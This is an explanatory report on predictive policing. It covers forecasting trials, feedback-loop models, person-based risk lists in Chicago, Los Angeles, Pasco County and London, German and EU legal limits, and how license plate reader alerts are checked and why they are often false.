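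In 2014, RAND evaluated a model that police in Shreveport, Louisiana, had built themselves. Each month, analysts used past crimes, juvenile arrests, calls about disorder and the season to estimate the chance of at least one property crime in each 400-foot cell. They colored cells orange if the chance was 40 to 60 percent and red if it was higher. In 2012, three districts got these maps, while three similar districts used ordinary maps of recent crime. All six had overtime money for special patrols. RAND found no statistical evidence that crime fell more in the districts with forecasts.

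The experiment covered only six districts, so it could easily have missed a real effect. It also didn't go to plan, because commanders never held the monthly meetings to agree on tactics and the hours officers put in fell by more than 60 percent. In the two test districts under one command, property crime dropped 35 percent relative to the control districts in the first four months, when the effort was greatest, but the drop didn't last. RAND couldn't tell whether the tactics or the extra hours had caused it. The third test district used different tactics and saw no significant change.

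Shreveport was a better example of decision support. Officers asked for more than the colored cells, so analysts added recent crimes, emergency calls and places patrols had just covered. In the more active command, a lieutenant went over all this with the analysts and chose where to send people. The lieutenant had information from outside the model and the authority to skip a red cell, which a printout of 20 unexplained boxes doesn't provide.

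The Philadelphia experiment instead tested what officers should do once they have a forecast. It randomly assigned 20 police districts to four groups. In the first, officers heard about the boxes at roll call. In the second, a marked car patrolled the boxes and did almost nothing else. The third group used an unmarked car in the same way. The fourth carried on as usual without access to the software. The property crime phase ran during the day shift for three months in the summer of 2015.

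Districts with marked cars had 31 percent fewer property crimes in the target areas than the model predicted without them, but with so few crimes, a gap that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.208). Roll-call reminders and unmarked cars made no meaningful difference. A second phase, on violent crime, had even fewer incidents and found no benefit. If any of these measures reduced crime in Philadelphia, it was the marked cars. The experiment did not test marked cars patrolling an ordinary hot-spot map, so it can't show whether the forecast added anything.

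The National Institute of Justice's *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment* recommends a cheaper first step, which is to compare the forecast map with the hot-spot map to see whether they would send officers to different places. If they wouldn't, there is little reason to buy the forecasts.

### When patrols fill in the records

All of these trials took the police records as given. But officers add to those records wherever they patrol, and the software then learns from the additions. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) works out the consequences with a mathematical model based on drawing colored balls from an urn.

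Suppose one officer covers two neighborhoods, A and B. The urn holds one red ball for every recorded crime in A and one black ball for every recorded crime in B. Each morning the officer draws a ball, goes to the neighborhood of that color and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of that color. In the first version of the model, these finds are the only new records.

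Now suppose A and B have the same amount of true crime, so the officer finds a crime on one visit in ten in either place. A starts with 10 records and B with 20, perhaps because police used to spend more time in B. The expected results over 300 days are as follows.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Records at the start | 10 | 20 |
| Days on patrol | 100 | 200 |
| Crimes found | 10 | 20 |
| Records afterward | 20 | 40 |

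B still has twice the records, and the new data seem to confirm the old. The officer found more crime in B only by being there twice as often. The expected split of patrols stays at one third to two thirds however long this goes on, and nothing in the records can correct it. Individual runs drift up or down by chance before they settle. A's final share follows a beta distribution with parameters 10 and 20, which has a mean of one third. A ends up with half the patrols or more in only about 3 percent of runs.

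If true crime rates differ even slightly, the result is worse. Ensign and colleagues prove that an officer who finds crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B will eventually go only to B. But this can take a very long time. With rates this close, B's records must grow about 2,000-fold before the ratio of A's records to B's falls by half. The theorem is therefore better evidence of the direction of the error than of what a department would see in five years. The shift is faster when the gap in crime rates is larger or old records drop out sooner. In a simulation with Oakland data in which old records gradually dropped out, the two busiest areas should have split patrols 57 to 43, but the busier one ended up with all of them.

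Calls from residents weaken the loop, because people phone the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. If the records in the 10-and-20 case include such calls, the split gradually returns to half and half. In the case of 10 and 11 percent, with calls and patrol finds weighted equally, A settles at 46 percent of patrols when 48 would be right. The error is small, but the calculation assumes that people everywhere report crime at the same rate. According to the federal Bureau of Justice Statistics, victims reported less than half of violent and property crimes in 2022, and an earlier bureau report found Black, Latino and lower-income victims more likely to report than white and richer ones.

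Ensign and colleagues propose discounting the crimes officers find in a neighborhood by how often they were sent there. After each find, the department draws a second ball and enters the crime only if the colors differ. In the example, a find in B goes into the records one time in three and a find in A two times in three. Over 300 days each neighborhood gains about seven records, and A's share of patrols rises from a third to nearly 40 percent and keeps rising toward half. Residents' calls aren't discounted, since patrols didn't produce them. The department can make this correction before the data reach the software, without access to the vendor's code. In simulations with PredPol's algorithm, the corrected forecasts hovered around the right split, though with a lot of noise. The researchers acknowledge that the method may fail where officers or residents record crime unevenly.

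Checking for feedback also requires a department to know which crimes its officers found and where it had sent those officers. Plainfield's reports didn't show whether an officer or a resident had reported a crime. When The Markup asked 38 departments for patrol logs, only two provided any, and the rest said that they had none or that the logs weren't public. A reviewer should ask for patrol logs and records of who reported each crime before accepting an assurance that feedback isn't a problem.

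### Who ends up under arrest

The best-known evidence on race comes from a simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a San Francisco nonprofit, which Lum summarizes in HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* (2016). They ran 2010 police records of drug crime in Oakland through the algorithm PredPol's founders had published, and for comparison they estimated where drug users lived from a national health survey. Recorded drug crime and estimated drug use were distributed very differently. In figures that Ensign and colleagues took from the same data, the area with the most police records had 609 incidents and a randomly chosen one had 7, although estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times higher in the first. The algorithm would have sent police disproportionately to Black and Latino neighborhoods, and it recommended those places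 even more once the simulation assumed that patrols found extra crime there.

One objection is that people don't necessarily use drugs at home. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* answers that about 65 percent of the incidents involved possession, which is more likely than dealing to happen near home. It also says that the feedback doesn't depend on the estimates. A more serious objection is that no department had made these predictions, as The Markup (2021) noted. Brantingham and colleagues add that place-based tools mostly use crimes that victims report, such as burglary, not drug arrests.

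They tested this on arrests from the Los Angeles trial, which had used only reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars. Neither the racial make-up of arrests (p = 0.70) nor total arrests in each division differed significantly between software days and analyst days. Inside the boxes, however, arrests rose from 33 to 61 in one division, 34 to 57 in another and 102 to 208 in the third. The researchers attributed this to the software's more accurate forecasts, because its boxes also had more crime and arrests per crime were no higher.

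In Southwest, the division with the most arrests, officers made 71 arrests of Black people in the analysts' boxes and 158 in the software's. They made 6 arrests of white people in each. The Black share of arrests was 70 percent in the analysts' boxes and 76 percent in the software's, a difference that could be due to chance. The test compares the software with the analysts, so it would find no difference if both sent officers to the same kinds of neighborhoods for the same bad reasons. Brantingham and colleagues say they can't tell whether the arrests were biased to begin with.

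They also had no data on stops. The Los Angeles police have about 1.5 million contacts with the public a year, and only 1.6 percent are arrests, so a study of arrests leaves out most of what a forecast might change. Stops in Shreveport give an idea of what happens in the other contacts. In the more active command there, officers in the predicted cells looked for people breaking ordinances or acting suspiciously, stopped them and asked about property crime nearby. They searched those with warrants or serious records.

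The simulation and the trial are compatible. Lum and Isaac showed what happens when a department feeds the algorithm records that mostly reflect where police have looked. The trial suggests that with reported property crime, over a matter of months, the software didn't make the mix of arrests noticeably worse than an analyst did. A department can find out which case is closer to its own by checking what data its system uses. To measure the effect on people, it should compare stops in the same squares on days with and without a forecast, broken down by race and by whether the stop turned up anything. The Markup made a similar comparison of arrests in 11 departments and found the same arrest rate in predicted areas whether or not the software had flagged them that day, which is consistent with officers ignoring the forecasts.

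### What departments use now

The Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in 2020, after their inspector general found too little data to show that it reduced crime, and its maker, Geolitica, shut down at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter, had bought HunchLab in 2018. It hired Geolitica's engineers and moved Geolitica's customers to a patrol-planning product called Resource Router. SoundThinking told The Markup that it was taking over some of Geolitica's algorithms but none of its crime prediction code. If so, a department that uses Resource Router can't cite the Los Angeles trial as proof that the software works.

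Some Geolitica customers had already lost interest in its predictions. In 2022 the company offered San Ramon, California, three levels of service, and the city took the cheapest. Only the most expensive included automatic daily patrol guidance. *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, published by the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favors limited government, notes that vendors now use labels such as data fusion and real-time intelligence instead of prediction. When prediction is only one part of a larger product, a reviewer may find no separate list of predictions to score.

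R Street rates risk terrain modeling above the other methods. Rutgers University researchers developed it to forecast crime from a place's physical surroundings, and anyone can look up why a place scored high. R Street cites evaluations in several cities in which targeted work at high-scoring places reduced crime. It also cites a 2024 review of place-based prediction in general, in which only 6 of 161 studies met the strictest standard of evidence.

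In Newark, New Jersey, the model showed that many aggravated assaults happened in vacant lots. A local housing organization used the results to choose which lots to build on first, and community groups turned others into well-lit green spaces.

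## Checking scores and lists that name people

A score can stay attached to a person for years, while a forecast for a square on a map lasts only for the shift. To find out what a score does to someone, a reviewer has to trace what goes into it, who sees it, what police do because of it, and how a person gets off the list. Departments can usually produce the formula, but what happens after the score is calculated depends largely on habit, so the reviewer also needs bulletins, visit logs and interviews with the officers who got the names.

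Auditors, reporters and lawyers have checked lists that name people in Chicago, Los Angeles, Pasco County and London. All four police forces described their lists as a way to set priorities or offer help, and in each case one can find the step at which a name on the list became a reason for police to turn up.

### Chicago's list of likely victims

Chicago's Strategic Subject List began as a forecast of who would be murdered. The first version, which reached commanders in March 2013, used joint arrests. A man had a first-degree link if police had once arrested him together with someone who later became a homicide victim, and a second-degree link if the victim was an arrest partner of his arrest partner. The model counted both kinds of link over five years, gave recent ones more weight and calculated his risk relative to the general public's, without measuring whether he had ever hurt anyone.

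Staff at headquarters adjusted the results using their own intelligence and sent the 22 district commanders a list of 426 people. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the pilot for RAND in *Predictions put into practice*. They interviewed commanders or their deputies in every district and watched 48 presentations at the department's management meetings. In more than two-thirds of the presentations, nobody mentioned the list. Commanders had no specific instructions, so they mostly told officers to contact the people on it. In seven districts officers looked for people at home or elsewhere, in ten they approached people they happened to notice, and in five they did both. Only one district had a program of letters warning people of the danger they were in. Its commander delivered them with a nonprofit that arranged services.

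Here officers treated a warning that a man might be shot as a reason to approach him. No one at headquarters seems to have decided this. Patrol officers received the names without a plan for using them, and making contact is what they know how to do.

The researchers compared the listed people with similar people who had links to homicide victims but had stayed off the list.

| Outcome over the following year | Listed people compared with similar unlisted people |
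|---|---|
| Shot | 0.80 times as likely (could be chance) |
| Murdered | 1.04 times as likely (could be chance) |
| Arrested for a murder | 1.57 times as likely (could be chance) |
| Arrested for a shooting | 2.88 times as likely |
| Had an officer write up a contact with them | 1.48 times as likely |

The list brought people more police attention and no measurable protection. The figure for shooting arrests is uncertain because it is based on only nine arrests among listed people and five in the matched group. But police said they looked at people on the list as possible suspects after a shooting, which could plausibly explain the difference. John Hollywood, one of the evaluators, said the program "just got lost" among other initiatives until police needed to find suspects, according to Fortune (2016).

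The forecast accurately identified people at higher risk, since those on the list were over 200 times as likely to be murdered as Chicagoans without a criminal record. But it was nearly useless for predicting who would be murdered. Only three of the 426 people listed were among the city's 405 homicide victims in the following year.

Police replied that RAND had tested an early version and that the program had "evolved greatly". The model's developers reported that 29 percent of the top 400 people on a later version were involved in gun violence within 18 months, which would be a far better forecast. But according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020), neither the police nor RAND evaluated versions two through five. The department was already using version five when RAND's report on version one came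 out.

By then the department was using the list to score everyone it had arrested in the previous four years, 399,412 people by July 2018, on their risk of being the victim or the offender in a shooting. Someone with one arrest for a nonviolent misdemeanor got a score, but a gunshot victim with no arrests didn't. Any officer could see the scores. From March 2015, officers also wrote them into arrest reports, which went to other agencies. Senior staff told the inspector general that no outside agency had access, but the county sheriff had access under a signed agreement, and prosecutors and the mayor's office received some scores.

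A written order let commanders use the scores as one of ten criteria for a program of tougher prosecution, though several commanders believed the scores were only for the custom notification program, which was meant to connect people at risk with social services. But a person who had received a notification could also face harsher charges at the next arrest, even if they had never been convicted of anything.

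Nobody updated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so staying out of trouble didn't help anyone get off the list. Arrests that ended in acquittal or dropped charges still counted. Officers also misread the scores. One district intelligence officer thought everyone with a score was a gang member, but the department had confirmed gang membership for only 16 percent of them. Chicago shut the program down in November 2019, after it had received $3.8 million in federal grants.

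### Los Angeles and the score that came afterward

Operation LASER had a simple points formula, but officers often ignored it. Staff visited eight of the city's 21 police areas for the Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019). Five of them picked people based on informal referrals from officers in the field, and three areas worked out the points afterward to enter the names in the database. Two areas didn't use points. Of the 637 people in the database, 112 had a score of zero. In these cases officers chose people on hunches, without advice from the software, and the database made those choices look calculated.

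The program targeted gun violence, yet three of the eight areas listed people whose only arrests were for property crime. Among the 255 people with detailed scores, 44 percent had at most one arrest for a violent crime, and about half had no arrest involving a gun.

Analysts wrote a bulletin about each listed person, and these bulletins led to stops. The City Attorney's Office had approved a warning for them, which said that the person was not wanted and that the bulletin alone could not justify a stop or an arrest. Of the 16 areas that gave the inspector general bulletins, only nine used the approved format. One area's bulletins told officers to stop the person, and its later ones told them to "develop reasonable suspicion to do so". The department's guidance said that officers who saw a listed person could stop him, interview him and let him go, and that "in many situations" stops should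 be legal. An officer who read all this could reasonably conclude that he should decide to make a stop first and then find grounds for it.

Almost 30 percent of the people in the database had no recorded follow-up. When officers tried to contact someone or check on their parole or probation, they failed to find the person about 70 percent of the time. The inspector general could tie only one complaint and one lower-level use of force to the list. But the office couldn't tell whether about half of the entries, including most of the arrests and stops, were related to the program. The list may have done little harm, or the records may have been too poor to show the harm.

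The guidance explained how to take someone in custody off the list but gave no other rule for removal. Each area had to keep at least 12 active names, with others in reserve to replace anyone who dropped off, so its list couldn't shrink below 12 however little crime there was.

Police suspended the list in August 2018 and drafted a narrower version that gave no points for gang membership or police contacts and included a right to appeal. They shut LASER down in 2019, according to the R Street Institute.

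The inspector general's review also covered PredPol, the software that predicts crime in small boxes on a map, and found its records unreliable too. Two computer systems tracked how long officers spent in the boxes. For 2018, the first recorded 3,877 hours in the Devonshire area and the second 901. In Harbor, the first recorded 9 hours and the second 373. Of the 24,247 visits that one system logged in January 2019, about 74 percent lasted less than a minute, so officers were probably driving past. The box with the most visits had a police facility inside it. Citywide, recorded patrol time rose 41 percent from 2017 to 2018 while vehicle crime fell 3 percent. The office sensibly declined to draw conclusions from those figures because the data were so unreliable.

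### Pasco County's visits

In Pasco County, people chose the names by hand, but this did not protect those on the list. The Tampa Bay Times' *Targeted* pieced together the method from the sheriff's manual and thousands of pages of other documents. Every three months, a computer scored people on their criminal records. They got points for each arrest, even if prosecutors dropped the charges, and for merely being a suspect. Scores rose further if they missed a court date, violated probation or appeared in five or more police reports, even as a witness or a victim. Analysts then reviewed the results and picked 100 "prolific offenders". With senior commanders, they also chose "Top 5" offenders, but the manual gave no criteria for that choice.

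The analysts could leave a name off the list, but the deputies who received it had much less choice, and nobody had to ask whether there was a reason to visit a house on a given day. Former supervisors told the newspaper that commanders asked at the end of each shift how many checks a squad had made, and that deputies who made too few could lose their assignments. The newspaper's main named sources inside the agency were three former officers, all of whom were suing the agency. They had a motive to make the program look bad, but the number of visits fits their account. Deputies made more than 12,500 checks in about five years on almost 1,000 people, at least one in ten of whom were under 18.

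Rio Wojtecki was 15 and had been arrested once, for sneaking into carports and stealing motorized bicycles. Deputies went to his home at least 21 times in about five months, although he already had a juvenile probation officer. The sheriff's office cited his associates and said he was in a gang, which he and his mother denied. Deputies kept going to the house of another teenager's mother to look for him, although he was under house arrest in a different county. Dalanea Taylor had been out of prison for nine months without a new arrest when deputies told a family friend that they would keep monitoring her for a "couple of years".

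Deputies also cited relatives for missing house numbers or overgrown grass, and one mother got a $2,500 fine for keeping chickens. Of the 21 families the newspaper interviewed, three had no complaints, and two of those were glad of the help with a difficult teenager.

The sheriff's office described the program as a way to "connect those who have previously offended with resources", according to Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program To Settle Lawsuit* (2024). But Wilson's *Case Closed* (2024) quotes an internal email in which a deputy wrote that "the goal is to get them to move away or go to prison". Although Wilson writes for the Institute for Justice, which represented the families, the email came out in the lawsuit.

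The sheriff also argued that the list worked and was fair. His office cited a 35.6 percent fall in property crime from 2011 to 2019 and a formula that ignored race and gender (Tampa Bay Times, *Read the Pasco Sheriff's Office response to our investigation*). The newspaper found no sign of racial targeting, but it found that property crime had fallen at similar rates in neighboring jurisdictions. The sheriff replied that his neighbors used the same approach, though four of them told the newspaper that they used no algorithm to pick offenders. Violent crime per resident rose 8 percent in the sheriff's jurisdiction while it fell in the area's seven other largest jurisdictions.

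Four residents sued in March 2021. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Taylor v. Nocco*, the judge dismissed their equal protection claim because people on a list of likely offenders aren't a group that gets special constitutional protection. The judge allowed their claims about searches, family association and due process to proceed.

The search claim shows why a list can so easily send police to a home. Officers need reasonable suspicion to stop someone on the street, but not to walk up to a front door and knock, since any visitor may do that. Lawyers call this permission an implied license, and it covers only what an ordinary visitor would do. A late-night visit with flashlights at the windows goes well beyond that.

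The parties settled in December 2024, just before trial. According to the Institute for Justice's *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), the checks at the plaintiffs' homes exceeded the implied license and interfered with their family relationships and their liberty. The four received $105,000, and the sheriff agreed never to bring back a similar program. The court kept the power to enforce that promise. Wilson calls the agreement an admission that the program violated the Constitution, but the text does not go that far. It notes that the sheriff denies liability and that the court had found his written policies "not facially unconstitutional". The trial would have addressed whether the policies were unconstitutional as deputies applied them, so no court ever ruled on that question.

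### London's Gangs Matrix

London's Metropolitan Police set up its Gangs Matrix in 2012, after the 2011 riots. The force scored people on police intelligence and evidence of violence and weapons offenses, then labeled each person red, amber or green. According to the force, the color showed how much harm an offender might do or how much danger a victim might be in. The list included both groups because the force wanted to protect people whom gangs exploited as well as catch offenders.

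That did little damage as long as only people who knew the background used the list. But police shared it with other agencies, and to a housing office or a school, a boy whom police had listed for his own protection looked like a gang member. The data protection regulator, the ICO, served an enforcement notice on the force in November 2018. BBC News' *Met Police's gangs database shared victims' data* quotes the notice as saying that the matrix held "a considerable number" of people with a risk score of zero, and that police shared their supposed gang links with third parties "to encourage enforcement against them". The ICO's *Metropolitan Police gangs matrix* says the database had a valid purpose but police used it unlawfully, partly because it didn't properly distinguish victims from offenders.

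Amnesty International calculated that 40 percent of the people on the Metropolitan Police's Gangs Matrix scored zero, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO finds Metropolitan Police's Gangs Matrix seriously breaches data protection laws*. Amnesty International UK's *Gangs Matrix* reports that 78 percent of those listed were black. In Doughty Street Chambers' *Met to overhaul 'racist' Gangs Matrix after landmark legal challenge*, the claimants' barristers list eviction, exclusion from school and loss of welfare benefits among the risks for people on it.

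Police removed 374 names, and in 2020 the regulator accepted that the force had complied. That didn't settle how people could find out whether they were listed. The Canary reported that Awate Suleiman, a musician, asked in 2019 but didn't learn until December 2021, after threatening to sue, that he wasn't on the list. The rights group Liberty took up his case, and the force settled in November 2022, days before the hearing. According to Liberty's *Met to overhaul 'racist' Gangs Matrix after landmark legal challenge* (2022), the force admitted that it had run the matrix unlawfully, agreed to remove most of the people on it, and promised to tell anyone who asked whether they were listed and who had received their data. The force later scrapped the matrix.

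### The police case for lists

A small minority of offenders commits most crime, so it makes sense for police to know who they are. The strongest figures supporting this come from London, where the matrix never held more than 3,881 names in a city of almost nine million. Yet a fifth of the murder victims in the first nine months of 2018 were on it, as were almost half of the suspects charged in 100 killings. The figure for suspects may partly reflect detectives checking the list first, as they did in Chicago. The figure for victims doesn't have this problem, and it shows that police had identified many of the people in greatest danger. But those people were still killed, so it isn't evidence that police used the information well.

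Saunders and colleagues also suggest that if the extra arrests for shootings in Chicago were of the right people, the list helped police solve crimes even though it prevented none. They cite a review that found promising results from programs in which police and community groups directly confront small numbers of active offenders, but people, not algorithms, chose those offenders.

The disagreement is mostly about how much harm a mistake does. The criminologist Richard Berk has argued that missing a future killer does more harm than wrongly flagging someone harmless, which would justify a long list. Saunders and colleagues reply that it depends on what happens to the people listed. An offer of job training does little harm to a wrongly listed person, but 21 home visits do a great deal. Even a "very high risk" person may have only a 1 percent chance of being involved in a homicide in a given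 year, so nearly everyone on such a list is a false alarm. A department should therefore choose the intervention before it decides how long the list can be, whereas Chicago and Pasco County decided the length first.

### What German and EU law allow

The court in Pasco County was going to judge the list by what deputies did to four people. In its judgment of February 16, 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court examined the power to analyze data itself. The laws at issue, in the states of Hesse and Hamburg, let police run automated analysis across their own databases. Hesse's police did this thousands of times a year on a platform from the American company Palantir.

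German constitutional law gives people a right to informational self-determination, meaning a say in what the state does with data about them. The court held that automated analysis interferes with this right beyond the original collection, because linking old records can reveal something new about a person. How serious the interference is depends on the data and the method. It is more serious if the data include witnesses and bystanders, if the software is self-learning, or if it rates how dangerous someone is.

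When the analysis seriously interferes with people's rights, the court requires the same conditions as for covert surveillance. Police may use it only to protect especially important interests, such as life or liberty, and only if facts point to a sufficiently specific danger. A legislature can set looser conditions if it strictly limits the data and the methods. The two state laws did neither, since they let police analyze almost any data to prevent future crimes. The court struck down Hamburg's law and gave Hesse until the end of September 2023 to rewrite its own. Hesse did so, and its police kept the software. Pasco's formula, which raised people's scores for having been witnesses, would very likely have failed this test.

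Since February 2, 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that assess or predict the risk of a person committing a crime "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on their personality traits and characteristics. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, give nationality, place of residence, debt and type of car as examples of such characteristics. The ban doesn't cover software that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

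This leaves a lot permitted. The ban generally doesn't cover forecasts about places. It also doesn't cover predicting who will become a victim, as Chicago's first model did, or estimating reoffending from more than profiling alone. The Act classes these last two uses as high-risk and imposes duties on design and oversight. A police force could also argue that an analyst's review, like the one in Pasco County, means the assessment isn't based "solely" on profiling. That argument ought to fail if the analyst adds no facts of his own.

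The Act's definition of AI is also not meant to cover programs that only carry out rules people wrote. A clerk could add up LASER's points on paper, so the ban may not apply to the crudest lists, even though it covers a more sophisticated and possibly more accurate model.

### Britain's newer prediction tools

The EU ban doesn't apply to police in Britain, where person-based prediction continued after the Gangs Matrix ended. In its February 2025 report *Automated Racism*, Amnesty International UK counted 32 forces that had used place-based tools and 11 that had used tools to profile or predict individuals. Amnesty campaigns for a ban on both, but the count comes largely from the forces' own answers to freedom of information requests. The Metropolitan Police replaced the matrix with a Violence Harm Assessment, which also ranks people. It separately runs V100, which ranks men by the harm they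 have done to women and targets those who have done the most. V100 is easier to defend than the matrix because it focuses on reported offenders and on building criminal cases against them.

In April 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch published documents about a Ministry of Justice study that officials had first called the "homicide prediction project". The study searched official data for characteristics that raise a person's risk of committing murder. The ministry said the work was only research and used only data on people with at least one conviction, but Statewatch read the data-sharing agreement as covering others too, including victims. Chicago's list also started as a research project, so the ministry's current intentions matter less than whether anything would stop a police force from using the scores later.

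The government's plans mostly concern places and general tools. In August 2025 it offered £4 million for prototypes of a map, due by 2030, that would predict where crime is likely. In its January 2026 white paper on police reform, it promised £115 million over three years for AI in policing, including a national center called Police.AI. Ministers have also promised a public register of police AI tools. It could make person-based lists easier to trace if each entry names everyone who receives the scores and explains how a person gets off the list, details that Londoners learned about the matrix only through a regulator and a lawsuit.

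## Checking a license plate alert before a stop

An officer can check a license plate alert much more easily than a forecast or a score, by comparing it with the plate on the car. Even so, police have held families at gunpoint because of one wrong digit. A proper check has several parts that each catch a different kind of mistake, so a department that does one part well can still endanger a driver by skipping another.

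### From the camera to the stop

The Roseville Police Department in California publishes its procedure for checking an alert. When a scanned plate matches the hot list, a dispatcher compares the photograph with the listed plate and asks the agency that listed the car whether it is still wanted. Officers then look for the car, read the plate themselves and repeat the number to the dispatcher. They may stop the car only after the department confirms an active criminal violation connected with it.

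Something can go wrong at every step.

| Step | Possible error | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Read | The software turns a 7 into a 2 or gets the state wrong | Reading the photograph, then the plate itself |
| Match | The listing is incomplete, or belongs to another state's plate or another kind of vehicle | Comparing state, make and color with the listing |
| Alert | The officer learns that the car is listed but not why | Opening the full record |
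| Visual check | The officer assumes that a colleague has already looked | Reading the number aloud to a dispatcher |
| Live record check | The owner has the car back, but the listing remains | Asking the agency that listed it |
| Stop | Officers draw their guns before finishing the checks | Finishing the checks first |

Most misreads involve characters that look alike, and dirt, glare or a plate frame makes errors more likely. Cameras on patrol cars may also scan numbers painted on a vehicle or building, according to the City of Seattle's *Surveillance Technology Usage Review*. EFF cites a study in which plate readers got the state wrong on one plate in ten.

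A correct read can also match the wrong car, because two states can issue the same number. Some states repeat numbers across plate types, such as car and trailer plates. *Did Flock misread license plates in 71% of police alerts?*, a blog post by the public relations firm Red Banyan, quotes an Illinois State Police manual on this point. A search of the national stolen-plate file does not filter by plate type.

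Incomplete listings can affect a whole fleet. In June 2026, police in Plymouth, Minnesota, detained Joel Feder, a car journalist who was test-driving a Range Rover. A California production studio had reported a plate lost during a photo shoot, and the resulting listing matched any plate with the same pattern. Many of the manufacturer's press cars carry New Jersey plates of that pattern. In *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over Stolen Plates*, Feder recounts an officer telling him that four other such cars were being tracked around Minnesota that week. Flock said the system had worked "correctly", according to Jalopnik's *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras Working*. Partial matches can help because witnesses rarely remember a whole plate. One reader commenting on Schneier's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (2026) described helping police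 find a weaving pickup with a partial plate and the make of the truck. But a partial match is only a reason to look at the car more closely, and it can't justify a stop by itself.

The live record check won't catch an outdated entry if the dispatcher just runs the plate through the same database again, so Roseville's dispatchers contact the agency that made the entry. How long a mistake lasts depends on who made the entry. In Los Angeles, the police department's own manual entries expire after three days. The county sheriff's entries do not expire automatically, and those in the state's database stay until the agency that made them removes them. Three Colorado drivers were pulled over repeatedly in 2025 and 2026 because officers had put their plates on a hot list by mistake.

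### Why most alerts can be false

A camera network can read nearly every plate correctly and still send mostly false alerts, because wanted cars are rare. An example shows how. The 93 percent in it is a figure Flock has given for its cameras, and the other numbers are assumptions:

- Cameras make 1,000,000 reads.
- 50 of the reads are of wanted cars.
- The software reads 93 percent of plates correctly.
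- One misread in 1,000 happens to match a plate on the hot list.

The software correctly reads the plates of 93 percent of the 50 wanted cars, which gives about 46 true alerts and misses three or four cars. It also misreads 7 percent of the other 999,950 plates, or about 70,000, and one in 1,000 of those misreads causes a false alert. About 70 of the 116 alerts, or 60 percent, are therefore false, even though only 7 in 100,000 reads cause a false alert.

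The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as changing one at a time shows.

| Change | True alerts | False alerts | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 70 | 60% |
| 99% of plates read correctly | 49 | 10 | 17% |
| One misread in 500 matches a listed plate | 46 | 140 | 75% |
| Only 10 wanted cars | 9 | 70 | 88% |

Better cameras therefore help a great deal. Having more wanted cars on the road also helps, although a longer hot list makes a misread more likely to match a listed plate. Real networks can produce many more alerts than the example. The Oakland Police Department's *Automated License Plate Reader Annual Report 2021* shows 2,503 hits from 1,980,132 scans, or about 1,260 per million. Oakland's list may have covered more than serious crime. In Maryland, most hits concerned registration or emissions problems, and about 0.2 percent of reads produced a hit, according to Red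 Banyan.

A careful look at the plate would eliminate nearly all of the 70 false alerts per million reads. If a department's officers caught nine in ten, they would still act on seven. The Wednesday Journal (2024) reported that eight cameras in Oak Park, Illinois, made about 4 million scans in a year. At these rates, a town with that many scans would wrongly stop about 28 drivers a year.

### What three departments found

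Roseville's figures show that a good visual check can keep misreads from leading to stops. In 2023 and 2024, Flock's cameras sent its police 1,427 alerts about stolen cars or cars linked to felonies. The department found that 1,011 (71 percent) were misreads, and it reports that none of those led to a stop or an arrest. The example above would give the same percentage if about one misread in 620 matched a listed plate.

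If the department's count is right, its officers caught every misread. No department has published a better rate of catching false alerts, though no outsider appears to have audited the count. It covers only misreads, so it doesn't show how many of the 416 correctly read plates belonged to cars that were no longer wanted.

Officers may find it easier to keep checking alerts when most are wrong, because they soon learn not to trust the system. The software misread one Roseville resident's plate at least six times, and a dispatch supervisor wrote that staff had memorized the plate. Another supervisor told the company in April 2025 that, of 17 plates its cameras had flagged in the past week, only one was right. Officers whose alerts are nearly always right have more reason to skip the check, so a department that buys better cameras should keep measuring how often its officers catch wrong alerts.

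Flock replied that Roseville was unusual because the city used older hardware, mounted its cameras higher and farther from the road than the company recommends, and photographed only the backs of cars. It said performance had since improved significantly, which the police disputed, according to Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time*. The cameras also failed to alert police to some cars they were looking for, according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*.

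Oak Park had a different problem, outdated records of stolen cars. Kevin Barnhart, who chaired the village's citizen police oversight committee, analyzed the first 21 months of its program, August 2022 through April 2024, in *May 2024 Flock Analysis*. Police scanned more than 5 million plates and made 37 stops, 32 of them for cars listed as stolen. In 15 of those 32, the listing was wrong because nobody had updated the state's police database. Other jurisdictions had reported 24 of the 32 cars stolen, and Barnhart argued that Oak Park's police could do little about records they didn't control. They could have asked the agency that listed the car before each stop, as Roseville does. That works only if someone there answers and knows that the owner has the car back.

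Every driver and passenger in the mistaken stops was Black, except in one case where the committee didn't know the person's race. Across all 37 stops, 76 percent of drivers were Black. The figures can't show whether this pattern came from the hot list, the location of the cameras or officers' choice of which alerts to pursue. Officers clearly did choose whether to act on alerts, since they made no stops from January through April 2024, although the cameras sent alerts on 140 stolen cars, 15 felony vehicles and 13 missing persons. The police blamed a staff shortage. Barnhart and three other members wanted the cameras removed, and the village ended the contract in August 2025.

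The largest count comes from Los Angeles, where the Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General reviewed alerts from August and September 2025 in its *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026). Cameras in patrol cars sent officers about 50,000 alerts on 5,911 different plates. Many alerts were duplicates, because several cars at one scene each got the same alert. In 161 cases, officers confirmed that the camera had read the plate correctly, but the car turned out not to be stolen. Officers recovered 337 stolen cars and arrested 74 people.

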